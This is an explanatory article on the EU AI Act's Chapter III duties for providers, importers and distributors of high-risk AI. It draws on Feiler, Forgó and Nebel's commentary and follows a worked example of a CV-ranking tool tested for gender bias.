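# Lukas Feiler's commentary on the EU AI Act: the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk AI

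## The commentary and the law it explains

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few AI practices, such as social scoring, and imposes transparency duties for systems like chatbots and deepfake tools. Its most detailed rules, in Chapter III, concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Chapter III sets requirements for these systems and duties for the people and organisations that build, certify, import, resell or use them.

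Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, explain the whole law article by article in about 500 pages. Lukas Feiler is a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie in Vienna, where he litigates over data protection, AI and platform regulation, and he also teaches AI law at the University of Vienna. Baker McKenzie's profile, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, lists Google among his clients and more than 25 cases against the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and Schrems's organisation noyb. It also mentions an earlier career as a software developer. He has represented public authorities too, but he knows the Act mostly from the side of the companies it regulates, which may affect his reading where a rule can be interpreted strictly or leniently. Nikolaus Forgó is a law professor at the University of Vienna, and Michaela Nebel is a Vienna lawyer. Forgó also co-edited a separate commentary with many contributors,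 Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke (2025), *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) act*, for which Feiler wrote on the Act's definitions.

### What the book offers

An article-by-article commentary prints each provision and then explains what its terms mean, how it fits with neighbouring provisions and other laws, and what to do where the wording leaves a gap. In older fields of law, much of that explanation summarises court rulings, but there are almost none yet on the AI Act. The publisher of a rival German work, *KI-Verordnung* (Heinze, 2026), gives this lack of rulings as the reason the Act needs especially close commentary. Rulings on the duties for high-risk AI systems are probably still some way off, because those duties do not apply before December 2027 and a dispute over them is unlikely to reach a judge sooner. Until then, a commentator has to work from the wording, the recitals (the numbered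 explanations at the front of an EU law) and comparisons with older legislation. The resulting interpretation is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that this limit also applies to the Commission's own readings.

The book opens with an introduction of almost forty pages, which presents the Act as product regulation (pp. 28–31) and later sorts the duties by role (pp. 36–48), so that an importer, for instance, can find its obligations on two pages. The commentary then follows the order of the Act and covers Chapter III on pages 149 to 272. The requirements for the systems themselves (Articles 8 to 15) take up 31 of those pages and the duties of the parties (Articles 16 to 27) another 42. The rest covers classification,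 standards, certificates, registration and the bodies that certify systems. All these counts include the printed law, so the explanation itself is shorter.

The commentary gives two pages to record-keeping under Article 12 and seven to the duties of deployers under Article 26. Some of what a reader needs for Chapter III is elsewhere, in the forty pages on the definitions in Article 3 and the twenty on Annex III. The contents list does not show which of the three authors wrote on which article.

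The commentary costs £195 in hardback, and only its contents list and the publisher's description are freely available. The rules below therefore come from the Act itself, as amended in July 2026, and each interpretation is attributed to whoever holds it. Only views Feiler has published openly are attributed to him. The October 2025 text is the first edition, and there seems to be no second edition or published review yet.

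### The Act as product-safety law

Under European product law, a manufacturer of goods such as toys or machinery must show that its product meets the legal requirements before selling it. The manufacturer often does this through its own checks and sometimes with an outside body. It then affixes the CE marking to declare conformity and sells the product across the Union, in most cases without needing a licence from any authority. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the product, ask for the paperwork and order it off the market.

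The AI Act extends the arrangement to high-risk AI systems. Its requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider shows that its system meets them through a conformity assessment. According to *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must carry out an internal assessment before they market a system, with third-party assessment for certain biometric systems, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Providers can make this easier by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance once they are cited in the EU's Official Journal.

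Checking a product before sale works better for lifts than for hiring software. Testing will usually reveal a lift cable that is too weak. A tool that ranks job applicants can work as designed and still push older applicants down the list, depending partly on who uses it and for which jobs. The legislators tried to address this by including fundamental rights alongside health and safety among the things the Act protects, and by giving duties to the organisations that use a system as well as to those that make and sell it. Much of the argument over Chapter III is about how well a pre-sale check can detect this kind of harm.

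### The applicant-ranking tool and the people around it

Suppose a company develops software for recruiters. The software reads CVs and application forms, scores each applicant against the job description and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The company trained the scoring model on records of past hiring.

Article 3 of the Act defines the legal roles of those who make and use this tool. The definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. A company that commissions the tool from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other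 than for personal, non-professional purposes, as an employer does when it uses the tool to fill vacancies. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

If the developer is based outside the EU and an EU company places the tool on the EU market under the developer's name, that company is the importer. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the tool available on the EU market, such as a software reseller. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations on its behalf. Under Article 25, an importer, distributor or deployer can become the provider, for example by putting its own brand on the tool.

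The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output in the Union. If a recruitment agency overseas ran the tool and sent the ranked list to an employer in Spain, the Act would apply to the agency.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* points out that two questions come before any classification: whether the software is an AI system, and what intended purpose the provider has specified.

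Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that has learned from past hiring which applications to favour meets this definition, but software that only applies rules people wrote, such as a filter that removes every applicant without a driving licence, should fall outside it.

The intended purpose is the use for which the provider says the system is meant, as shown by the instructions for use, the promotional and sales material and the technical documentation taken together. A system therefore can't be classified by its label alone. If the provider calls a tool a "document viewer" in the manual but advertises in the sales brochure that it shortlists the best candidates, shortlisting candidates is also part of the intended purpose.

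Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The product route in Article 6(1) has two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment under that law. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed this route. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the old definition of "safety component" was too unclear and could have covered more systems than the risk justified. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could bring quite a few systems back in, such as a comfort feature in a vehicle that may be dangerous when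 it fails.

The applicant-ranking tool is instead high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 4 of that annex covers employment, and its first item is AI for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The tool analyses applications and evaluates candidates, so it clearly falls under this item. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use.

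#### The exception and its limit

A system on the Annex III list can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exception applies where the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
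- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

Examples of narrow procedural tasks in Recital 53 of the Act include detecting duplicates among a large number of applications and turning unstructured data into structured data. Examples of preparatory tasks include translating documents before someone assesses them.

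The provider of the ranking tool cannot rely on the fourth condition by arguing that the tool only prepares a decision the recruiter makes. Under the last sentence of Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it performs profiling of natural persons. The Act takes its definition of "profiling" from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. Scoring applicants for their fit to a job meets that definition, however carefully a human reviews the list afterwards. The provider's argument is also doubtful on the facts, since a recruiter with 400 applications and an hour to spare will mostly read the top of the list.

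The exception can cover simpler tools. Software that only copies CVs into a common template probably qualifies, but it would no longer qualify if its maker added a "match score".

A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment before marketing the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to the national authorities on request. The provider therefore classifies its own system first, and an authority may review that classification later, in keeping with the product-safety model. The Commission can add or modify conditions for the exception if there is concrete and reliable evidence that systems under Annex III pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that protection requires it.

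The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on this. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that a draft came out on 19 May, with a consultation until 23 July and adoption planned for the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. A provider that departs from the guidelines would be wise to record its reasons.

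### The new dates

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first original deadline. The provider of the applicant-ranking tool and the employers who use it therefore have sixteen more months to comply.

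The main reason was that the standards, national authorities and assessment structures needed to support the law were not ready. In the recitals, the legislators say these delays made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

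Feiler, Forgó and Nebel published nine months before the Omnibus amended the Act, so readers of the first edition have to correct for the changes. Most obviously, the Omnibus changed the dates. It also changed the definition of a safety component, softened the Article 4 duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and moved the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, which covers more parties. It did not change the wording of the Article 6(3) exception or the limit for profiling, the provisions that decide the applicant-ranking tool's classification.

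## A company designs a tool that ranks job applicants

Because the applicant-ranking tool is high-risk, its provider has to build it to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The commentary by Feiler, Forgó and Nebel covers these articles on pages 162 to 190 and gives the most space to data and accuracy, at six pages each. Article 8 ties all the requirements to the tool's intended purpose and the state of the art, so a provider may have to do more in 2030 than in 2027 to meet the same requirements.

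In this invented example, the provider tests the tool on 2,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%), so a woman is 60% as likely as a man to be shortlisted (0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6). At the men's rate, the tool would have shortlisted another 120 women. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of this size among 2,000 applicants, but it easily could among 50 men and 50 women, where the same rates would put 15 men and 9 women on the shortlist.

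The Act sets no minimum for this ratio, not even as a rule of thumb. American guidelines on employee selection from 1978 used four fifths as a rule of thumb, so 0.6 would be too low. The provider has to work out what to do about the result from several open-ended provisions in the Act.

### Finding and reducing the risk

Article 9 requires a risk management system for the tool's whole lifecycle. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider repeats four steps. First, it identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Third, it looks for further risks in the data it gathers after the sale. Fourth, it adopts measures to address the risks it has found. The 0.6 belongs in the first step, as a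 risk to the right to non-discrimination.

Misuse here means a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every application, a recruiter who rejects everyone ranked below the top twenty without reading their applications is misusing the tool, and the provider should foresee this. The Act is unclear about whether the provider must then take measures against the risks of misuse. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only against the risks from intended use, while Article 9(5) refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. A provider could rely on the narrower wording to argue that it need only evaluate the risks of misuse, not take measures against them, but this would be risky because Articles 13 and 14 also require it to deal with misuse.

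The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It must then add safeguards, where appropriate, against risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore not enough if a feasible change to the model would solve the problem. Suppose the provider finds that the model deducts points for career breaks, which are more common among the female applicants. It removes that factor, retrains the model and tests again. The tool now shortlists 28% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of about 0.86.

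The provider can stop there only if the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who judges or by what standard. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In the commentary that Forgó co-edited, Schneeberger, Hötzendorfer and Tschohl's chapter on Article 9 interprets the softer final wording, "technically feasible", as leaving room to weigh a measure's cost against its benefit. Other scholars are more doubtful. The final wording does not mention cost, and a cost-benefit test would require the provider to put a price on a lost chance of a job for people who have no say.

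Article 9(8) somewhat limits the provider's freedom by requiring it to test the tool before marketing it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The Act sets no pass mark, but the provider must set its own before it sees the results. If it set a minimum ratio of 0.8, the first version fails and the second passes. If it set 0.5, both pass, and an authority that objects would have to show that 0.5 was not appropriate for a hiring tool.

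The provider must document all of this. EN 18228 may eventually give providers a method to follow. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, identifies it as the newly developed standard for risk management under Article 9.

### The data behind the scores

Article 10 covers the data sets a provider uses to train, validate and test a model. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the tool's intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits these qualifiers and describes the data sets as "representative, and free of errors", a standard no large collection of CVs could meet. The Commission notes that its summaries are not binding, so a provider should work from the article itself.

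The data must also suit the applicants the tool will rank and the setting where employers will use it. Records of office hiring in Vienna may be a poor basis for ranking nurses in Portugal. The provider must keep track of where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. Applicants usually send a CV to get a particular job, so the provider may need a separate justification under the GDPR to train software on their data.

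The most useful item for the ranking tool may be the duty to state what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Records of past hiring measure whom recruiters chose, and the provider can only assume that these were the best candidates. If the recruiters preferred men, a model trained on those records will rank men higher, so even complete and error-free data can produce a ratio of 0.6. For this reason Article 10 separately requires the provider to examine the data for biases that may harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them.

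Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, object to the emphasis on data sets. They argue that adjusting the model or its output sometimes reduces bias more reliably than rebalancing the training data. They would let the provider choose the method if it can show that the bias has gone down, or at least give it a defence if it has corrected an imbalance at a later stage. Their proposal seems sensible for the change to the career-break factor. Adjusting the output is legally riskier in hiring, because a lower cut-off score for women would itself treat applicants differently by sex and could conflict with equality law.

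The study also argues that Article 10 wrongly implies that discrimination law covers all handling of training data. It interprets the Court of Justice's case law as covering preparatory work only if that work has a concrete link to a protected activity, a decisive influence on the outcome and sufficient publicity. It proposes that Article 10 set independent quality standards for general-purpose data collection. The argument matters less to the maker of the ranking tool, because the study uses data compiled specifically for employment screening as its example of where discrimination law does apply.

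### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether the tool disadvantages a group, the provider needs to know which applicants belong to that group. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data. The glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists them: data on health, genes, race or ethnicity, sex life or sexual orientation, political, religious or philosophical views, and trade union membership, as well as biometric data used to identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so the provider can compute the 0.6 under the GDPR's ordinary rules. But it needs an exception to run the same check for ethnic minorities or people with a disability.

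That exception is now in Article 4a, formerly Article 10(5). According to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the provider of a high-risk system may use such data only as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- the provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
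- only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or has access to it;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties could be the hardest condition to meet. Read literally, it stops the provider from sending the data to an outside auditor and stops an employer from giving its applicants' health data to the provider for a bias test.

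The Omnibus left these conditions unchanged but extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not oblige any of these additional parties to look for bias. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, states that a deployer's actions can also cause bias. It adds that the exception should be available early so that providers can lawfully test for bias while they prepare for the high-risk duties.

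Hacker and colleagues had called for both changes in November 2025. They wrote that under the old timetable, developers could use sensitive data to remove bias only once their systems already had to comply. The EU's data protection board (EDPB) and data protection supervisor (EDPS) backed the general aim of the Omnibus in a joint opinion in January 2026, but according to the National Law Review, they wanted any such processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" requirement for everyone who relies on the exception.

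It is still unsettled whether a provider relying on the exception also needs an ordinary ground for processing under Article 6 of the GDPR, typically its legitimate interests. Hacker and colleagues think it does, because they read the exception as lifting only the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. They asked the legislators to make this clear. The recital instead calls Article 4a a "legal basis", which might lead a provider to think it needs nothing more. But the recital links that basis to the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data, which supports their reading. A careful provider would document both grounds.

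### The file, the logs and the instructions

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before marketing the tool and to keep it up to date, so that an authority or a notified body can assess whether the tool complies. Annex IV lists the contents: a general description, the development process and design choices, the data, the tests, the oversight measures, the risk management system, later changes, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring after sale. For the data sets, VDE mentions origin, scope, characteristics, labelling and cleaning procedures, and a way of tracing versions.

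Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider should therefore file the first test, with its ratio of 0.6, alongside the second. If it kept only the better result, the file would not explain why the provider changed the model, and that change is the best evidence that its risk management worked.

Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to slightly larger companies called "small mid-caps". Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission is to produce, and notified bodies must accept it. Only the paperwork is simplified, so a start-up must still test for bias.

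Article 12 requires that the tool be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the tool in operation. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of a ranking tool has to decide which events are relevant. It would probably want to log at least the model version, the job description, the scores and any change a recruiter made to the ranking. Without a record of those changes, nobody could later tell whether recruiters ever disagreed with the tool. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

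Article 13 requires the tool to be transparent enough for an employer who deploys it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures, maintenance and, where relevant, how to read the logs. With so much to include, it is hard to make them both concise and complete.

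The instructions need to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider might prefer to leave out the 28% and 24%, but the same article also requires it to disclose, without that qualifier, any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. If the gap is wider for part-time jobs, for example, the employer needs to know before using the tool to fill one.

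Applicants receive none of this information under Articles 11 to 13. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, complained to Hacker and colleagues that little of the information under the Act is available to the public or to groups like his. The file will be useful to them mainly through what an authority does with it.

### Human oversight

Under Article 14 the provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

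- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Stopping the tool is simple, since the recruiter can go back to reading applications in the order they arrived. Automation bias is harder to address. The provider has to enable recruiters to "remain aware" of it, and a one-line warning on the screen might satisfy that wording, but awareness may change little for someone with hundreds of applications to read. Because oversight must be effective, the provider probably has to do more. The tool could hide the scores until the recruiter has read a few applications, or regularly show them some lower-ranked candidates.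 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14.

An override button does not help much with the problem in the example. If twenty men and twenty women applied for a vacancy, the tool would shortlist six men and about four women at the original rates, and most recruiters would not find that odd. The pattern appears only over many vacancies, so someone has to look at the totals. A provider that takes Article 14 seriously would therefore build in a report on shortlisting rates by group, where the employer may lawfully hold the data, and specify who should read it. Article 26 covers how the employer must organise its own oversight.

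An unnamed European AI company told Hacker and colleagues that Europe insists on a human in the loop partly "because it sounds good", and that managers' subjective performance ratings are no fairer than automated ones. That may be true of many managers, but a biased tool affects applicants at every employer that buys it, rather than just one manager's team.

### Accuracy, feedback and attacks

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's lifecycle but sets no numerical threshold. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

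Accuracy has no obvious meaning for a ranking tool. If the provider measures how often the tool agrees with past recruiters, a biased tool can score very well. Hacker and colleagues object more generally that accuracy misleads whenever the thing to be found is rare. Suppose 10 of 400 applicants are suitable. A tool that rejects all 400 is right about 390 of them, so it is 97.5% accurate but useless. Hacker and colleagues propose that Article 15 and Annex IV refer to "appropriate performance", measured in ways that suit the context, such as the share of suitable candidates the tool finds or the differences between groups.

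This would be an improvement, though perhaps a modest one. The Act already defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Article 15 mentions "other relevant performance metrics", and Article 9 requires test metrics that fit the purpose. The provider can therefore already report better measures, but a provider in a hurry may report a single accuracy figure because "accuracy" is the word in Article 15's heading.

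Robustness includes dealing with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations. If the tool favours men, employers hire more men, and the next round of training data will contain more successful male applicants. The duty in Article 15 to address these loops applies to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A provider that retrains the model once a year and releases a new version might argue that its tool does not continue to learn. The provider would still have to deal with the loop under Article 10, which requires checks for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

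The provider's cybersecurity duty is to protect the tool against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes defences against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. In recruitment, the attacker may well be an applicant, such as one who hides text in a CV to raise their score.

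### How far open wording can work

Much therefore depends on the meaning of words such as "acceptable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently". The Bertelsmann study offers some evidence of how companies deal with them. In September and October 2025 the researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, mostly video calls of 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants. Two researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, who chose participants to cover a range of views. The results are evidence of what kinds of problem exist, but not of how common they are. The interviews also took place before the Omnibus, when companies still faced a deadline of August 2026.

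The participant most like the invented provider was Empion, which makes AI for human resources. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, said Empion had started risk analyses and validation early, and called the requirements "by no means unfeasible". But Zerhusen also thought full compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies, and asked for a 20-page brochure of guidance. On Article 10, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology firms, described a "compliance dilemma" between testing for bias and protecting sensitive data. A legal technology company said it had no real insight into how others had trained the open-source models it used. The study quotes no participant on Article 15, so the criticism of "accuracy" is the study's own.

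Companies repeatedly described documentation as one of the Act's heaviest burdens. The forklift maker Jungheinrich would rather register a system than maintain "20 or 50 required documents" for it. The bank N26 found that existing German rules on risk management already covered most of what Article 9 requires. A maker of hiring software is usually not subject to such rules, so it faces less duplication but has to build more from scratch. Hacker and colleagues propose eventually removing employment from Annex III and regulating it in a separate directive on AI at work, which would require consultation with employers and unions.

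In its interview, the software company SAP argued for open wording because legislators cannot predict every use or technical change. It said the law should set principles and leave more to manufacturers' judgement. The shortlisting example supports this up to a point. The ratio of 0.6 depends on the provider's cut-off, and the same scores could give a different ratio for the top 5% of applicants than for the top half. A fixed minimum would encourage providers to choose a cut-off that gives a favourable ratio and then stop checking. A single accuracy figure for both hiring tools and medical devices would also make little sense.

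The argument is weaker for "acceptable" risk, because the provider is judging harm to other people, and reducing that harm would cost it money. The argument also helps little with daily work. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, told the researchers that programmers know what to do with a technical standard but not with a legal text. Until there is a harmonised standard for risk management, the provider's best protection is probably to choose a demanding threshold before testing and record its reasons.

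## Certifying, importing and reselling the tool, and who counts as its provider

Before a tool can be sold, its provider must make sure it meets Articles 9 to 15, run a quality management system, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the tool. Article 16 lists these duties, and a company that becomes the provider under Article 25 takes on all of them.

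### The provider's organisation

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for developing the tool, testing it and monitoring it after sale. Its thirteen elements include design control, data management, incident reporting and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. The provider also needs a procedure for managing modifications, which matters once anyone retrains the model. Feiler, Forgó and Nebel discuss the article on pages 194 to 197.

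A provider may scale its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour needed for a compliant tool. Article 63 also lets some smaller firms meet certain elements of the system in a simplified way. Before July 2026 only microenterprises had this option. The European Parliament and Council extended it to all small and medium-sized enterprises without "partner" or "linked" enterprises, but not to small mid-caps. A start-up may therefore lose the option if a larger company owns a quarter of its shares. The Commission has yet to settle which elements firms may simplify, but its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the subject as planned.

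Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the tool reaches the market. An authority investigating an applicant's complaint two years later should therefore find the test reports. But the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so the record of how the tool scored that applicant may be gone.

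Suppose the provider set a minimum ratio of 0.8 between women's and men's shortlisting rates, and an employer reports a ratio of 0.5 for part-time jobs. If the provider has reason to think that the tool does not comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. It must tell its distributors and, where applicable, the importer, the authorised representative and the employers using the tool. If the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with the employer that reported the problem and inform the market surveillance authorities.

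### Assessing the tool before sale

Article 43 sets different assessment procedures for different systems, and the applicant-ranking tool goes through internal control under Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. No outsider takes part, so the company that chose the threshold of 0.8 and ran the test also decides whether the tool passed. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools by delegated act, but for now an authority will usually see the documentation only after the sale, if at all.

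The rules are stricter for biometric systems listed in Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission adopts when standards are missing. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. Its certificate lasts up to four years and is renewable.

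AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the relevant product law. For example, the assessment already required for a medical device must also cover the AI requirements and the quality management system. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside body by following standards. They can still do this only if they also apply standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. The Omnibus settled that a system covered by both a product law in Section A of Annex I and the Annex III list follows the product procedure.

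After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 and so takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with the GDPR. A provider unsure whether it has the right to train on old CVs should settle this before signing. For software, the CE marking can be digital, as long as users can find it easily.

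Finally, the provider registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49. The public entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Rejected applicants can therefore get some information about the tool without an authority's help, but the only test results they can see there are those in the instructions.

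### One standard so far

The law firm CMS's note *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that relying on a harmonised standard gives an organisation a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof in its favour. An authority can still rebut the presumption.

So far only the standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, offers this benefit. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application to 14 October, after the Commission published the implementing decision. The standard covers the provider's organisation, and a provider could follow it fully and still sell a tool with a ratio of 0.6. It can therefore support a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but not with the requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy.

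The lack of other standards affects providers of biometric systems most. Without standards or common specifications for the requirements themselves, these providers can't choose internal control and need a notified body. The maker of the ranking tool can do its own assessment whether or not such standards exist.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry before it had a positive result. National members and stakeholders can comment in that enquiry, but their comments will be left for the next version. Work on that version is to begin immediately after publication, so providers should expect early revisions.

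### What importers and distributors check

If a Canadian developer sells the tool through a Dutch importer, Article 23 requires the importer to verify four things before placing it on the EU market:

- the developer has carried out the conformity assessment;
- the technical documentation exists;
- the tool bears the CE marking and comes with the declaration and instructions;
- the developer has appointed an authorised representative in the EU.

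The importer must keep the tool off the market if it has sufficient reason to think that the tool does not comply, or that the tool or its documents have been falsified. The importer need not repeat the bias test. But if the file contains only the first test, with its ratio of 0.6, and no explanation, the importer would struggle to claim that it saw no reason for doubt. If the tool presents a risk, the importer must also inform the developer, the authorised representative and the authorities. The importer must keep the declaration and instructions for ten years.

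Article 24 requires fewer checks of a distributor than of an importer. A distributor must check the CE marking, the declaration and the instructions, and whether the provider and any importer have put their names and addresses on the tool or its documents. It must also verify that the provider has a quality management system, which is not on the importer's list. A distributor can hardly audit a developer's internal procedures, so it will probably ask for written confirmation.

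The distributor must withhold the tool if the information it already has gives it reason to think that the tool does not meet the requirements. If the distributor discovers the problem after selling the tool, it must correct, withdraw or recall the tool, or make sure that the provider or importer does.

### The importer puts its own brand on the tool

Article 25, which Feiler, Forgó and Nebel cover on pages 215 to 220, determines when someone other than the original provider becomes the provider. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, according to the Commission's online copy of the amended text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). If the Dutch importer relaunches the tool as its own product, it becomes the provider and needs its own quality management system, declaration and registration.

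It can be hard to tell whose brand a software product carries. Philipp Schöbel, writing in DFN-Infobrief Recht (2026), a legal newsletter for German universities, calls companies that become providers in this way "quasi-providers". Drawing on German commentaries, he writes that the design of the user interface may decide whose brand it is, and that a name in the instructions for use may sometimes be enough. This is awkward for importers, because Article 23 requires them to put their name on the tool or its documents. The sensible distinction is probably between a name marked "imported by" and one that users would take for the maker's.

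The Canadian developer is then no longer the provider of the rebranded tool, but it must cooperate closely with the importer. Since the Omnibus, this duty expressly includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing, where relevant. The duty does not override trade secrets. A breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower).

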